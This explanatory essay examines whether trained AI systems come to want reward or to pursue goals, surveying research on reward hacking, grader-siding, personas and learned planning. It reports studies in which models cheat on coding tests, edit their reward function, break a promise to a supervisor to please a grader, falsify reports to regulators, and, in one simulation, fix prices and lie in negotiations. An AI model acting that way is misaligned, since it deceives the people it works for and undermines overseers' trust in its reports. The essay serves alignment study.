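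Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with a policy that maximises reward, but Turner says their conditions don't hold in the real world. If they did, and an extremely rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, the learner would be bound to travel there and become an addict. Any real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so engineers don't build agents that explore that way.

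His other conclusion is that reward is a different sort of thing from utility. The reward of 1 in the calculation above only determined how far the scores would move, and didn't rank any outcomes. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, observes that standard reinforcement learning uses one number both to update the learner and to define what the learner is supposed to maximise. He thinks these two functions are separate in animals. When a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, the reward from the cheese raises the value that the mouse's brain assigns to the sound. On his account, the reward is evidence of value, much as light on the retina is evidence of distance, and the mouse pursues the value. An agent like that has no reason to press its own reward button, because it would only be giving itself false evidence. It can still go wrong if its signals mislead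 it systematically, as sweetness may mislead an animal about which foods are healthy.

### The replies

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under Turner's essay that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to favour reward-seeking over time. The two policies earn the same only if the reward matches the task perfectly, which he calls an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of training on human ratings, where a system can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like. Steve Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's claim, that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward, and this version holds up best. He argued that completing the task and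 getting reward coincide early in training, so a system may come to want either or both. If it has come to want the task and is clever enough, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

Other critics object that the argument covers only a narrow class of methods. A note that Turner added in 2023 limits it to policy-gradient methods that have no model of their environment. Some systems use a reward, or a prediction of one, when they choose what to do. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches through possible continuations and favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning. Engineers can turn a chat model into a crude optimiser by having it write ten answers and sending the user the one that a reward model (a program trained to predict human ratings) scores highest. These systems can reasonably be said to aim at a score, but a planner aims at its own prediction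 of reward, which may be wrong. In CoinRun, an agent that planned using the critic network's estimates would have headed for the wall at the end of the level.

Policy-gradient training can also produce a policy that tracks reward. Suppose a machine has two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time. A policy with no inputs settles on one lever and keeps pulling it after the change. If the policy instead has a memory and receives the reward from each recent pull as an input, the same training method can produce one that acts to see more reward, switching levers after a few failures even once its parameters are fixed.

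So a system trained with policy gradients may still seek reward. But training a system on reward doesn't always make it want reward, since the lever-puller without a memory got the same training and wants nothing.

Turner's third premise is weaker for language models. By the time reward training starts, a model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning, so n can be 1 from the start. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. He has since accepted that his argument about early training doesn't apply to language models, and he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he used to.

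Some evidence suggests that reward training uses general concepts a model already has. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, researchers trained several language models in a maze of neutral symbols and extracted the internal patterns that accompanied reward and punishment. When they added the punishment pattern to a model's processing during unrelated tasks, the model described itself negatively, refused more often and kept abandoning its own lines of reasoning. The researchers conclude that training had drawn on the model's existing estimate of how well it is doing relative to its goals. A desire for reward could develop from such an estimate, although the estimate is not itself a desire for reward.

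### Four motives with the same score

Some engineers see little to argue about. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) says of cheating models, "The policy is maximizing reward, as we are training it to do".

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* uses "reward" to mean the combined output of everything that checks the model, so a policy that gets past one of the checks still counts as maximising reward. That may be right as a claim about how well the policy scores, but it doesn't settle whether the policy wants reward, because a policy made entirely of habits could score just as well.

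In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way of thinking about this that they call the behavioural selection model. The idea, in the summary given by *Physics of RL*, is that a pattern of thought which goes along with high reward will become more common during training. Several motives can tie for first place. Take a coding assistant that earns a reward of 1 whenever its program passes a set of tests:

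| Motive | Why its programs pass | If it learns that the grader favours a style users dislike | If it is sure that nothing is scoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants reward | Passing earns reward | It adopts the style | Hard to predict, since there is no reward to get |
| It wants the task done | Working programs pass | It writes what users want | It writes working programs |
| It wants something else, for which a high score is useful | A high score stops its developers from retraining it, for example | It adopts the style while the score matters | It pursues the other thing |
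| It has a bundle of habits | The habits formed on programs that passed | It keeps its old style | It keeps its habits |

Real systems may well mix these. Turner expects capable agents to have some desire for reward, but not as their main desire. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a natural guess for what an AI would want, because it is a simple goal and needs no extra reasoning about what the reward is good for, but that the same holds for similar goals, such as wanting to influence what the AI does once it is deployed.

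Whether training favours thoughts about reward over ordinary skill depends on how varied the training is, according to the toy model in *Physics of RL*. Let p be the probability that the system reasons about reward on a given attempt, S its average reward when it does, and L its average reward when it doesn't. Its expected reward is then

p·S + (1 − p)·L

and gradient ascent raises the log-odds of reasoning about reward at the rate p(1 − p)(S − L). Suppose p is 0.01, S is 0.8 and L is 0.5. The rate is about 0.003. If ordinary skill is equally easy to learn, its own log-odds rise at (1 − p)·L(1 − L), or about 0.25, which is more than 80 times as fast. With one kind of task, the system will probably learn the job and close the gap between S and L before reasoning about reward becomes common.

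If the system instead trains on 100 kinds of task, and reasoning about reward carries over from each to all the others while ordinary skill doesn't carry over at all, the pushes towards reasoning about reward add up to about 0.3. That is more than the push towards skill on any one task. In the simulations, systems that rarely reasoned about reward at the start needed more varied training before the habit took over. The model's creator built in the assumptions that reasoning about reward earns more reward and carries over well, and warns against taking the details seriously. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. Still, companies train language models on very varied tasks, and Turner conceded in 2022 that training on tasks ranging from mazes to sonnets might reinforce thoughts about reward.

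### Training on honest answers only

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, show that the thinking behind a rewarded answer can matter a great deal. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was incorrect. For example, a test might state that the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 is 20. To pass every test, the model had to write a program with a special exception for the incorrect test, which the researchers counted as cheating.

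Researchers first told a model to pass the tests even if that meant making exceptions, and that otherwise it would get no reward. It cheated in 28% of its answers. They collected several answers to each problem and removed all the cheating ones, using another language model and some checking by hand, which left 146 honest answers. Then they deleted the instruction to cheat from the prompts and trained the model on the honest answers. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated significantly more than before training. When they left the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same answers made it cheat less.

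The likely explanation is the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. In half of the 146 pieces of reasoning, the model mentioned the tests. In 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. Training reinforced this focus on the tests along with the honest code that followed it. Turner, who mentored the project, had suggested that correct labels might still produce bad behaviour, and he counts the result as a success for his way of thinking about reward.

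The result is fairly narrow. Several readers pointed out that if you delete an instruction and train on the answers it produced, you teach the model to behave as if the instruction were still there. Engineers already use this method to make good prompts permanent. The researchers didn't try training on the answers without the reasoning, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible. Because the model writes its reasoning out, training copies it directly, so the experiment is weaker evidence about hidden computations. GPT-4.1, which cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less after the training, though still more than when the instruction stayed in. Azarbal and colleagues don't think that commercial models cheat for this reason. They did show that engineers can judge every answer correctly and still make a model more inclined to aim at the tests, though the model may have acquired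 nothing more than a habit.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Telling the motives apart requires cases where the response the grader would score highest differs from the one somebody else wants. One method for doing this builds on work by Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on invented documents describing what reward models rate highly and found that it then behaved accordingly. Because they meant to make a model that gets high ratings from reward models, their result shows that such a system is possible, but not that ordinary training produces one.

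Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took up that question at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, together with OpenAI. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which, say, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer for-loops. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

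(rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't)

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. The researchers also convert the rates to log-odds to compare features whose usual rates differ.

The swap matters because in earlier trials the documents described only one party's preference, and models drew conclusions about the others. A model might decide that users must like comprehensions because the grader rewarded them, and a model that only wanted to help users would then have looked like a reward-seeker. The researchers put the preferences into training documents rather than the prompt because capable models often recognise a preference stated there as a test. OpenAI's gpt-5.5, for example, treated such a prompt as a test and answered in the style that users wanted.

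The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, it correctly identified whom each model favoured. The model trained to please the grader, for instance, favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, though it means the method isn't yet precise.

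Then they applied it to four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew on average from the early snapshots to the late ones. The way the models weighed users, leadership and a fictional EU law against each other changed comparatively little, so the later models were not just more easily swayed by documents in general. The growth was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two.

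In the most striking test, which involves a lie, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its coding task without the tool.

| Snapshot | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished |
|---|---|---|
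| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript, the late model recalls that leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, reasons that the grader will run unit tests, then makes the promise and breaks it. The researchers picked that transcript for its clarity. A second test, in which the model can falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

Habit alone doesn't easily explain these numbers, because the late model did different things in the same situation depending on what it had learned about the grader. Its behaviour also comes close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. In the right-hand column, where leadership wants the task done but the grader doesn't reward it, the late model mostly gave up the task. Documents about honesty may have made the model more honest in general, as both sets did with the early model, but that would lower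 both figures in a row and so doesn't explain a gap of 78 points.

Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or for what reward would bring, and their definition deliberately covers both. The results also don't describe the public version of o3, which had further training.

### What learned cheating leads to

If reward training makes models attend to their graders, we would expect models that have learned to cheat to attend to them even more. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, and found that learning to cheat had increased reward-seeking in both. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

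MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked for wider effects by training language models in coding environments that the company uses to make its products. Some models discovered ways to cheat, and those models then misbehaved on unrelated tests as well. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied the same effect outside a company's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and found some of the same misbehaviour. One reader noted that it was rare on every test except one, called Frame Colleague, and that the error bars were wide. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that cheating had even less effect on other behaviour. Its models learned to cheat in particular contexts and sometimes found new ways to cheat in new environments, but they changed little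 beyond seeking success or reward where it was easy to get.

The Anthropic result is, if anything, evidence against the idea that cheating models want reward. A system that wanted only reward would have no motive to misbehave where misbehaviour earns none, so harm that spreads to unrelated situations looks more like a change in the model's general habits or character. The models that cheated wherever it was easy but otherwise stayed much the same fit reward-seeking better, although a learned tendency to take shortcuts would produce the same behaviour.

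### Does reward hacking show a desire for reward?

Turner argues that "reward hacking", which people often cite to refute his essay, covers two different things. One is finding an unintended way to satisfy a task's scoring rule, as when a model writes the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem. The other is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the code that computes it. He thinks nearly all the cases observed so far are of the first kind, while his essay was about the second. He also warns against taking it at face value when a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else.

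The one-step calculation supports him. If writing in the expected answers earns a reward of 1, the training program makes that action more probable, just as it did with action A. This doesn't require the system to want reward.

But the same calculation undermines the evidence that Turner prefers, because whether a model tampers with its reward is a poor test of whether it wants reward. He gives weight to an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, in which Claude could edit its own reward function and did so in well under 1% of trials. A model that badly wanted reward might still leave the function alone because it expected to be caught, or because doing the task was easier. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes test environments with deliberate loopholes, in which language models learned, among other tricks, to manipulate a score field that the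 researchers had left exposed. If those edits earned reward, training would have strengthened them like any other rewarded action, and the models may not have wanted anything.

Better evidence comes from how a model behaves when its beliefs about the grader change, and from what happens inside it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easily it could cheat in them, and that its unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. So that representation helped produce the behaviour, as the doormat score did in the delivery robot.

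Turner predicts that, without instructions or examples telling a system to maximise reward, no published result will show ordinary reward training producing a system that both chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and interferes with the reward signal. The late o3 snapshot acquired its preference for the grader in ordinary training, and in the promise test it gave up the task 91% of the time when it believed that honesty would score better. But that test covered only one kind of task, and the model did not interfere with how its score was computed, so the result does not contradict the prediction.

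## Whether a system trained to predict text can pursue goals

Many people take the opposite view of language models, that a program that only matches text can have no aims and so cannot set out to harm anyone. The clearest defence of this view is in Warren Powell's 2024 essay *If You Want to Know What AI Does*. Powell, an emeritus professor at Princeton who works on optimisation in transport and logistics, advises anyone who wonders what an AI system does to look at its objective function.

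### Powell's argument

Powell sorts AI into seven levels. Level 1 is programs that follow written rules. Levels 2 to 4 are models fitted to data, from simple regression up to language models. Levels 5 and 6 are methods for making decisions, including Dantzig's linear programming. Level 7 is AI that surpasses people, which he regards as science fiction. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers fit a model f(x|θ) by choosing the parameters θ that make its outputs differ as little as possible from the right answers in a dataset. For a language model, the right answer is the next word.
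2. So the model cannot pursue any objective except matching its training data. It will never minimise a cost, maximise revenue, or save or take lives.
3. Planning requires an objective that states what the planner is after, and a description of how the world responds to each action, which Powell calls the physics of the problem.
4. Neural networks have neither, so they cannot plan.
5. Programs at levels 5 and 6 can plan, but each works only on the problem whose physics somebody has written into it.
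6. Managing a fleet of hostile robots takes planning with explicit objectives, so no amount of training will produce a neural network that can do it.

When ChatGPT first came out, he also asked it for the shortest path from his house to the airport. It answered with left and right turns along real local streets that did not connect. When he asked again later, it told him to use a navigation system such as Google Maps, which he considered a good answer.

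### From the loss to the function

The first premise is right, but the second does not follow from it. The training program reduces the mismatch by changing θ, and the finished model does not pursue a small mismatch. The program that returns 1.6x has no data points to match, and a language model writing a letter has no right answer to compare its words with. So the loss does not give the finished model a single objective that excludes all others. What the model can do depends on what the function f computes.

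That function may well compute plans. Suppose each input is a road map with a start and a destination, and each right answer is the first turn of the shortest route, supplied by a navigation program. Training minimises exactly the mismatch in Powell's first premise. But on maps that were not in the training data, only a function that works out shortest routes in some way will get every turn right. Training might instead produce a function that always turns towards the destination, which works in most towns but fails where a river blocks the way. That would show only that training can fail to find a function that plans, whereas Powell claims that it can never find one.

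Powell's own account of level 6 also counts against the fourth premise. At that level, a policy chooses each decision, and engineers tune its parameters to reduce the total cost. He says policies come in four classes, the first of which includes every function that machine learning uses. A neural network can therefore be a policy tuned to minimise cost, and engineers usually call this tuning reinforcement learning. ChatGPT had already been trained on reward when Powell asked it for directions.

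### What has overtaken the essay

Powell's claim that a neural network will never try to raise revenue or cut costs is plainly out of date. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay by researchers at Anthropic, mentions a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business and maximise its profits. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut its own costs, although this was only a simulation.

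An assistant that can write and run code can find shortest paths by writing a route-finding program. Powell could reply that the program does the planning. That would be a fair point about the network alone, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what the whole system can do. His broader claim that neural networks cannot plan was already doubtful when he made it, as studies of networks that play chess and solve puzzles show.

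Powell is right on several points. A loss on text does not measure distance, so fluent directions may not get anyone to the airport. When somebody can write down the costs and constraints, a solver like Dantzig's finds the best plan, but a language model is not guaranteed to. He is also right that "AI" covers very different methods and that somebody has to choose the objective. People now often choose a language model's objective by typing a sentence.

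### Why predicting text involves goals

Suppose a collection of stories contains many scenes at the same street corner, with a bakery to the left and a station to the right. Half the characters are hungry and half have a train to catch. An earlier sentence says which, and 95 per cent of them turn towards the place they need. A model that ignores the earlier sentence can do no better than give each direction a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses it can give the likely direction a probability of 0.95, which lowers the average loss to 0.20. Gradient descent therefore favours a model that connects what people want with what they do.

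If the trained model is then given a new opening in which Anna is hungry, it will probably continue with her turning left, towards the bakery. With a sentence about a train instead, it would have her turn right, towards the station. The parameters encode a general connection between aims and actions, with no preference for bakeries over stations, and Anna's particular aim comes from the text.

Real stories need more than this. Marks and colleagues gave a model without post-training the start of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. The model wrote that David had been after the same job for months and gave her a lukewarm reference. To write this, they argue, it had to keep track of what each character wanted and knew. Powell's failed directions are a useful check on such examples, because a plan in a story, unlike a route, doesn't have to work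 as long as it is believable.

### Simulators and role-play

If the characters have goals, does the model have any? *Simulators* (2022), an influential essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a text predictor to the laws of physics. The laws govern both a person walking to work and a rock rolling downhill, but they do not share the person's aims. The essay argues that we should likewise distinguish the simulator (the trained model) from the simulacra (the characters and things in the text it produces).

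The essay's main claim, the "prediction orthogonality thesis", is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objectives and any degree of skill, up to the limit of its own ability. For example, the same model can write both sides of a quarrel. Better prediction doesn't always produce cleverer characters, since a model that accurately predicts a foolish person will write foolish things.

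janus also gives a reason why such a model would not resist interference. During this kind of training it never writes any of the text it learns from, so training gives it no direct incentive to influence what it will read next. If a scene ends and a character disappears, the model simply predicts whatever follows. A character who wants to survive may say so at length, but the model has had no training in keeping characters alive.

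Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe chat systems in similar terms and suggest a test. A user asks a chat system to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, asks some questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the system generates that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. A person who had chosen an object at the start could not do this. On their account, the system has a range of objects that its answers have not yet ruled out, rather than one object in mind, and it plays a character in the same way.

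Shanahan and colleagues extend the idea to falsehoods. In their example, a system is prompted to play a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's age but not its mileage, and another knows the mileage but not the age. To stay in character, the system has to lie to the first about mileage and to the second about age, so someone who plays both buyers can detect the lies. They attribute the intention to deceive to the dealer character and hold that the underlying model has no beliefs or goals.

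The test reveals less about newer systems. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a system could keep a hidden monologue and write the object down there. Reasoning models, which produce private text before they answer, can do this, so they can keep to one choice or plan through a long task. Shanahan and colleagues also describe models before any reward training, and they say it is unclear how well their account applies afterwards.

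Even where the account holds, it is only partly reassuring because, as Shanahan and colleagues point out, a system that can send email or use a bank account can do real harm while playing a part. If the car dealer takes a buyer's money, the buyer needs it back whether or not anyone meant to cheat him.

### The assistant as a learned character

Chat assistants behave much more consistently than a model that will play any character. Marks and colleagues explain this with what they call the persona selection model: a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and post-training selects one of them as the assistant and refines it. On this account, one can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would have given that answer.

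This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code becomes hostile in other contexts too. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably malicious in other ways, and the model takes on that character. When the training prompts ask for insecure code, the same answers fit a character who is following instructions, and the wider hostility does not appear. Marks and colleagues also cite research on GPT-4o, which found that an internal feature that strongly controlled this hostility was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.

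A character can also pick up goals from fiction. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this. More likely, the model completed the text with a well-known example of a secret goal an AI might have. A model's statement about its goal is therefore poor evidence of what goals training has given it.

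Companies now deliberately shape their models' character. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026), a lecture on post-training, describes training meant to build traits, values and a manner of speaking into a model's parameters. It adds that, as of mid-2026, the subject was largely unexplored in the public literature.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour is explained by the character the model plays. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it has alien aims and only plays the character, an idea people often illustrate with a masked, tentacled monster called a shoggoth. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among characters. For example, a chatbot trained to keep users talking could learn to switch to whichever character holds the user's attention. The system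 as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters wants that.

One experiment is hard to explain on the operating-system view. The researchers wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails, and stopped just before the result. The model was therefore completing the user's words rather than its own, and it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held across 50 variants with different tasks, including ones where tails brought the pleasant task. The model from before post-training typically gave heads and tails about equal probability, so post-training had produced a preference that affected text outside the assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues also offer evidence against the monster view. They observe that post-trained models usually continue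 ordinary text outside a conversation much as they did before post-training, and show no sign of a hidden plan.

### What reward and instructions add

Reward training changes what the model's probabilities mean. If engineers rewarded every story in which Anna catches her train, the model would soon have her go to the station far more often than people did in the original stories. It would still output a probability for every word, but those probabilities would no longer estimate what anybody is likely to write.

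Reward training also weakens janus's reason for expecting indifference. A model rewarded for finishing a long task learns from its own text, and what it writes early becomes part of its later input. Training can therefore favour early steps that make later success easier, such as taking notes or disabling a check. This does not settle whether such a model comes to want the reward itself.

Marks and colleagues think that post-training mostly reuses characters the model already has, because that is an easy way to produce the answers that training rewards. They cite mixed evidence on how much post-training can add. In one study, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but in another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. They expect that much more post-training would make goals more likely to develop outside any character.

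A trained model can also be given a goal through an instruction, without any change to its parameters. For example, a company might instruct it to "run this shop and maximise profit". The model processes this instruction, along with everything that has happened since, each time it generates a word. Other software sends the model's orders to suppliers and adds their replies to the text. If the instruction were to minimise waste instead, the same model would place different orders.

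Stories contain many people who state an aim and then act on it, so a text predictor can follow instructions to some extent even before post-training. Early researchers got an untuned model to act as a rudimentary assistant by showing it fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant was helpful. Post-training makes the model follow instructions more reliably, and long practice on tasks makes it better at carrying them out. An assigned goal is easy to replace, but it may not include the limits its author had in mind, just as the instruction to maximise profit did not mention price-fixing.

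### Networks that search

A network must encode an instruction somehow to act on it, but it need not compare possible actions and pick the one that serves the instruction best. A well-trained habit could produce the same actions. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an "optimiser" only if it searches through options in this way, using a scoring rule it contains.

A training program is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through settings of the parameters. Sometimes the network it finds is an optimiser too. Hubinger and colleagues call this mesa-optimisation, and the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", by contrast with "meta". They stress that the term means only that the network runs an optimisation algorithm, not that it contains a separate agent.

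Hubinger and colleagues draw an analogy with evolution, in which plants only follow fixed responses while people also plan, and for aims of their own. They warn that a network that plans as people do may optimise when nobody intended it to, and may optimise for the wrong objective.

Language models fit this scheme awkwardly. A text predictor might search for the most accurate next word, which would make accuracy its objective. Or, when the text is a record of a chess game, it might search for a move that wins for White, and then for one that wins for Black. In the second case, the text determines what the network searches for, so the network may have no single objective.

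### Looking for plans inside networks

The best-documented case of planning in a network trained by matching comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program in which a neural network suggests moves and a separate search program examines them. Engineers train the network largely by making its suggestions match the moves favoured by the slower search. This is the kind of loss in Powell's first premise. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner and colleagues, 2024) studies the network with the search switched off. The network alone suggests a move in a single pass.

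The researchers used puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to solve without thinking ahead. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. In a method called activation patching, the researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, copied the numbers for one square from the second run into the first, and measured how far the odds of the right move fell. The odds fell far more than for most other squares when the copied numbers came from the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Some parts of the network carried information from that square back to the square of the first move. A probe, a small program trained to read the internal numbers, identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

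*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) traced look-ahead further and found effects from the fifth and seventh moves in the line, counting both players' moves. The probe was much less accurate by the seventh move, which seems to be near the limit. The paper also found evidence that the network considers more than one possible continuation, but how much the future moves mattered depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The network also does not always act on what it has worked out. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles whose solutions the network seemed to "forget" and concludes that learned priors, meaning general expectations about which moves are good, can override its look-ahead.

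The second case is Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from reward, with no search program and no built-in model of the rules. Using probes, they could read from the agent's internal numbers the direction from which it would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would push a box off it. These plans became more accurate as the agent did more computing. The researchers then made levels with a short route and a long one, and when they wrote the long route into the agent's internal numbers, the agent tended to take it.

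Taufeeque and colleagues studied the same kind of network and found that it sometimes moves in circles before a hard stretch, which gives it extra steps to compute. It was built for levels of 10 by 10 squares, but they modified it to solve larger ones. In later work, they traced how it extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The strength of the signal along a path works rather like a score and helps determine which path the network keeps.

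The third case is a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had it complete rhyming couplets. After a first line that ended in "grab it", they found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had begun writing the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the second line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that led up to "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

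These experiments show that neural networks can plan. In all three, the network represents something it has not yet done, and changing the representation changes what it does now. The experiments provide less evidence about goals. The model followed the planted "green" even though it did not rhyme, and so gave up the rhyme that the plan was for. The Sokoban agent likewise took a worse route once that route was put into its internal representation. Both interventions changed the plan and left open what, if anything, the network was using to judge plans. A stronger test would change how the network judges plans, as the engineer did when she changed the delivery robot's score from doormats to dustbins and watched it find new routes.

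The Sokoban network comes closest to Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it has competing paths and something like a score. But it learned from reward, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, so only the chess network is evidence of planning learned mainly by matching. All three plans are also limited to a board or a line of verse. Even clear evidence of search might not settle whether a network has a stable goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but say they are not sure it is necessary or sufficient for them.

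### Objectives that a system makes for itself

Powell's last complaint is that no existing AI can initiate an idea. A person can decide to learn the cello, but a model that runs a shop needs instructions before it acts. Gershman suggests that the ability to create new objective functions may be an important part of human-like intelligence, and proposes a way for a machine to do it.

His agent chooses a goal, such as the end of a certain maze, and gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching it. It also keeps an estimate, V̂, of how much reward it expects from where it stands. A second function, which he calls a subjective function because it depends on the agent's own state, scores the possible goals. His candidate is expected prediction error, the total surprise that the agent can look forward to. The surprise at each step is the reward received plus the new estimate (slightly discounted) minus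 the old one. When one adds up the steps, with the usual discount for later ones, every estimate cancels except the first, which leaves

U = V − V̂

where V is the reward that the agent would in fact collect on average. With some invented numbers:

| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maze it has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A maze it can do better than it thinks | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A maze it knows it can't solve | 0 | 0 | 0 |
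| A maze it overrates | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

The agent picks the second maze, gets better at it, loses interest and moves on. It would gain little by declaring everything rewarding, because its estimates would rise to match and the surprise would disappear.

Gershman finds something similar in children. In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds faced pencils fixed to a wall, some within easy reach and some that required a jump. Most of those told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to make a game of it tended to jump. In another, all the children told to get some stickers walked straight to the box, but when told to play, most followed a spiral marked on the floor. The children at play chose their own goals and then pursued them efficiently.

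Gershman says the proposal is not yet a practical algorithm. A designer still has to write the rule that scores the goals, and Gershman notes that the whole arrangement can be redescribed as an ordinary learning problem with a single fixed reward and a larger set of situations. But the designer could not tell from the rule alone which goals the agent would have next year, because those would also depend on what the agent had learned by then.

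## Measuring goal-directedness in trained systems

The engineer who changed the delivery robot's score for doormats had the unusual advantage of knowing where in the program to look. Researchers studying a trained network usually have a record of what the system did, and sometimes they also have the numbers inside it. They have tried to measure goal-directedness from both.

### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

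In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. They define a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function predicts its actions better than assuming it acts at random.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on and goes one way. Suppose it goes towards the cheese nine times in ten. An observer who thinks it moves at random gives each direction a probability of 0.5, and the natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693. An observer who thinks it wants cheese also has to allow for mistakes. The measure therefore considers every success rate the mouse could have and, for each one, takes the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the mouse except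 its goal and its competence. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which is why the method has the name maximum entropy goal-directedness. Its predictions have the form

probability of an action = e^(β × expected utility of that action) / (the sum of the same expression over all actions)

where β stands for competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and at a very high β it nearly always takes the best action. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the value of β that predicts this mouse best is about 1.1, which gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.9. The average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse does is then

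0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325

and the score is the improvement over random guessing, −0.325 − (−0.693), or about 0.37 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.)

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.37 |
| 8 times in 10 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.37 |

A mouse that avoids cheese gets the same score as one that seeks it, because the cheese's position is equally useful for predicting what either mouse will do. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score for avoidance could be made negative.

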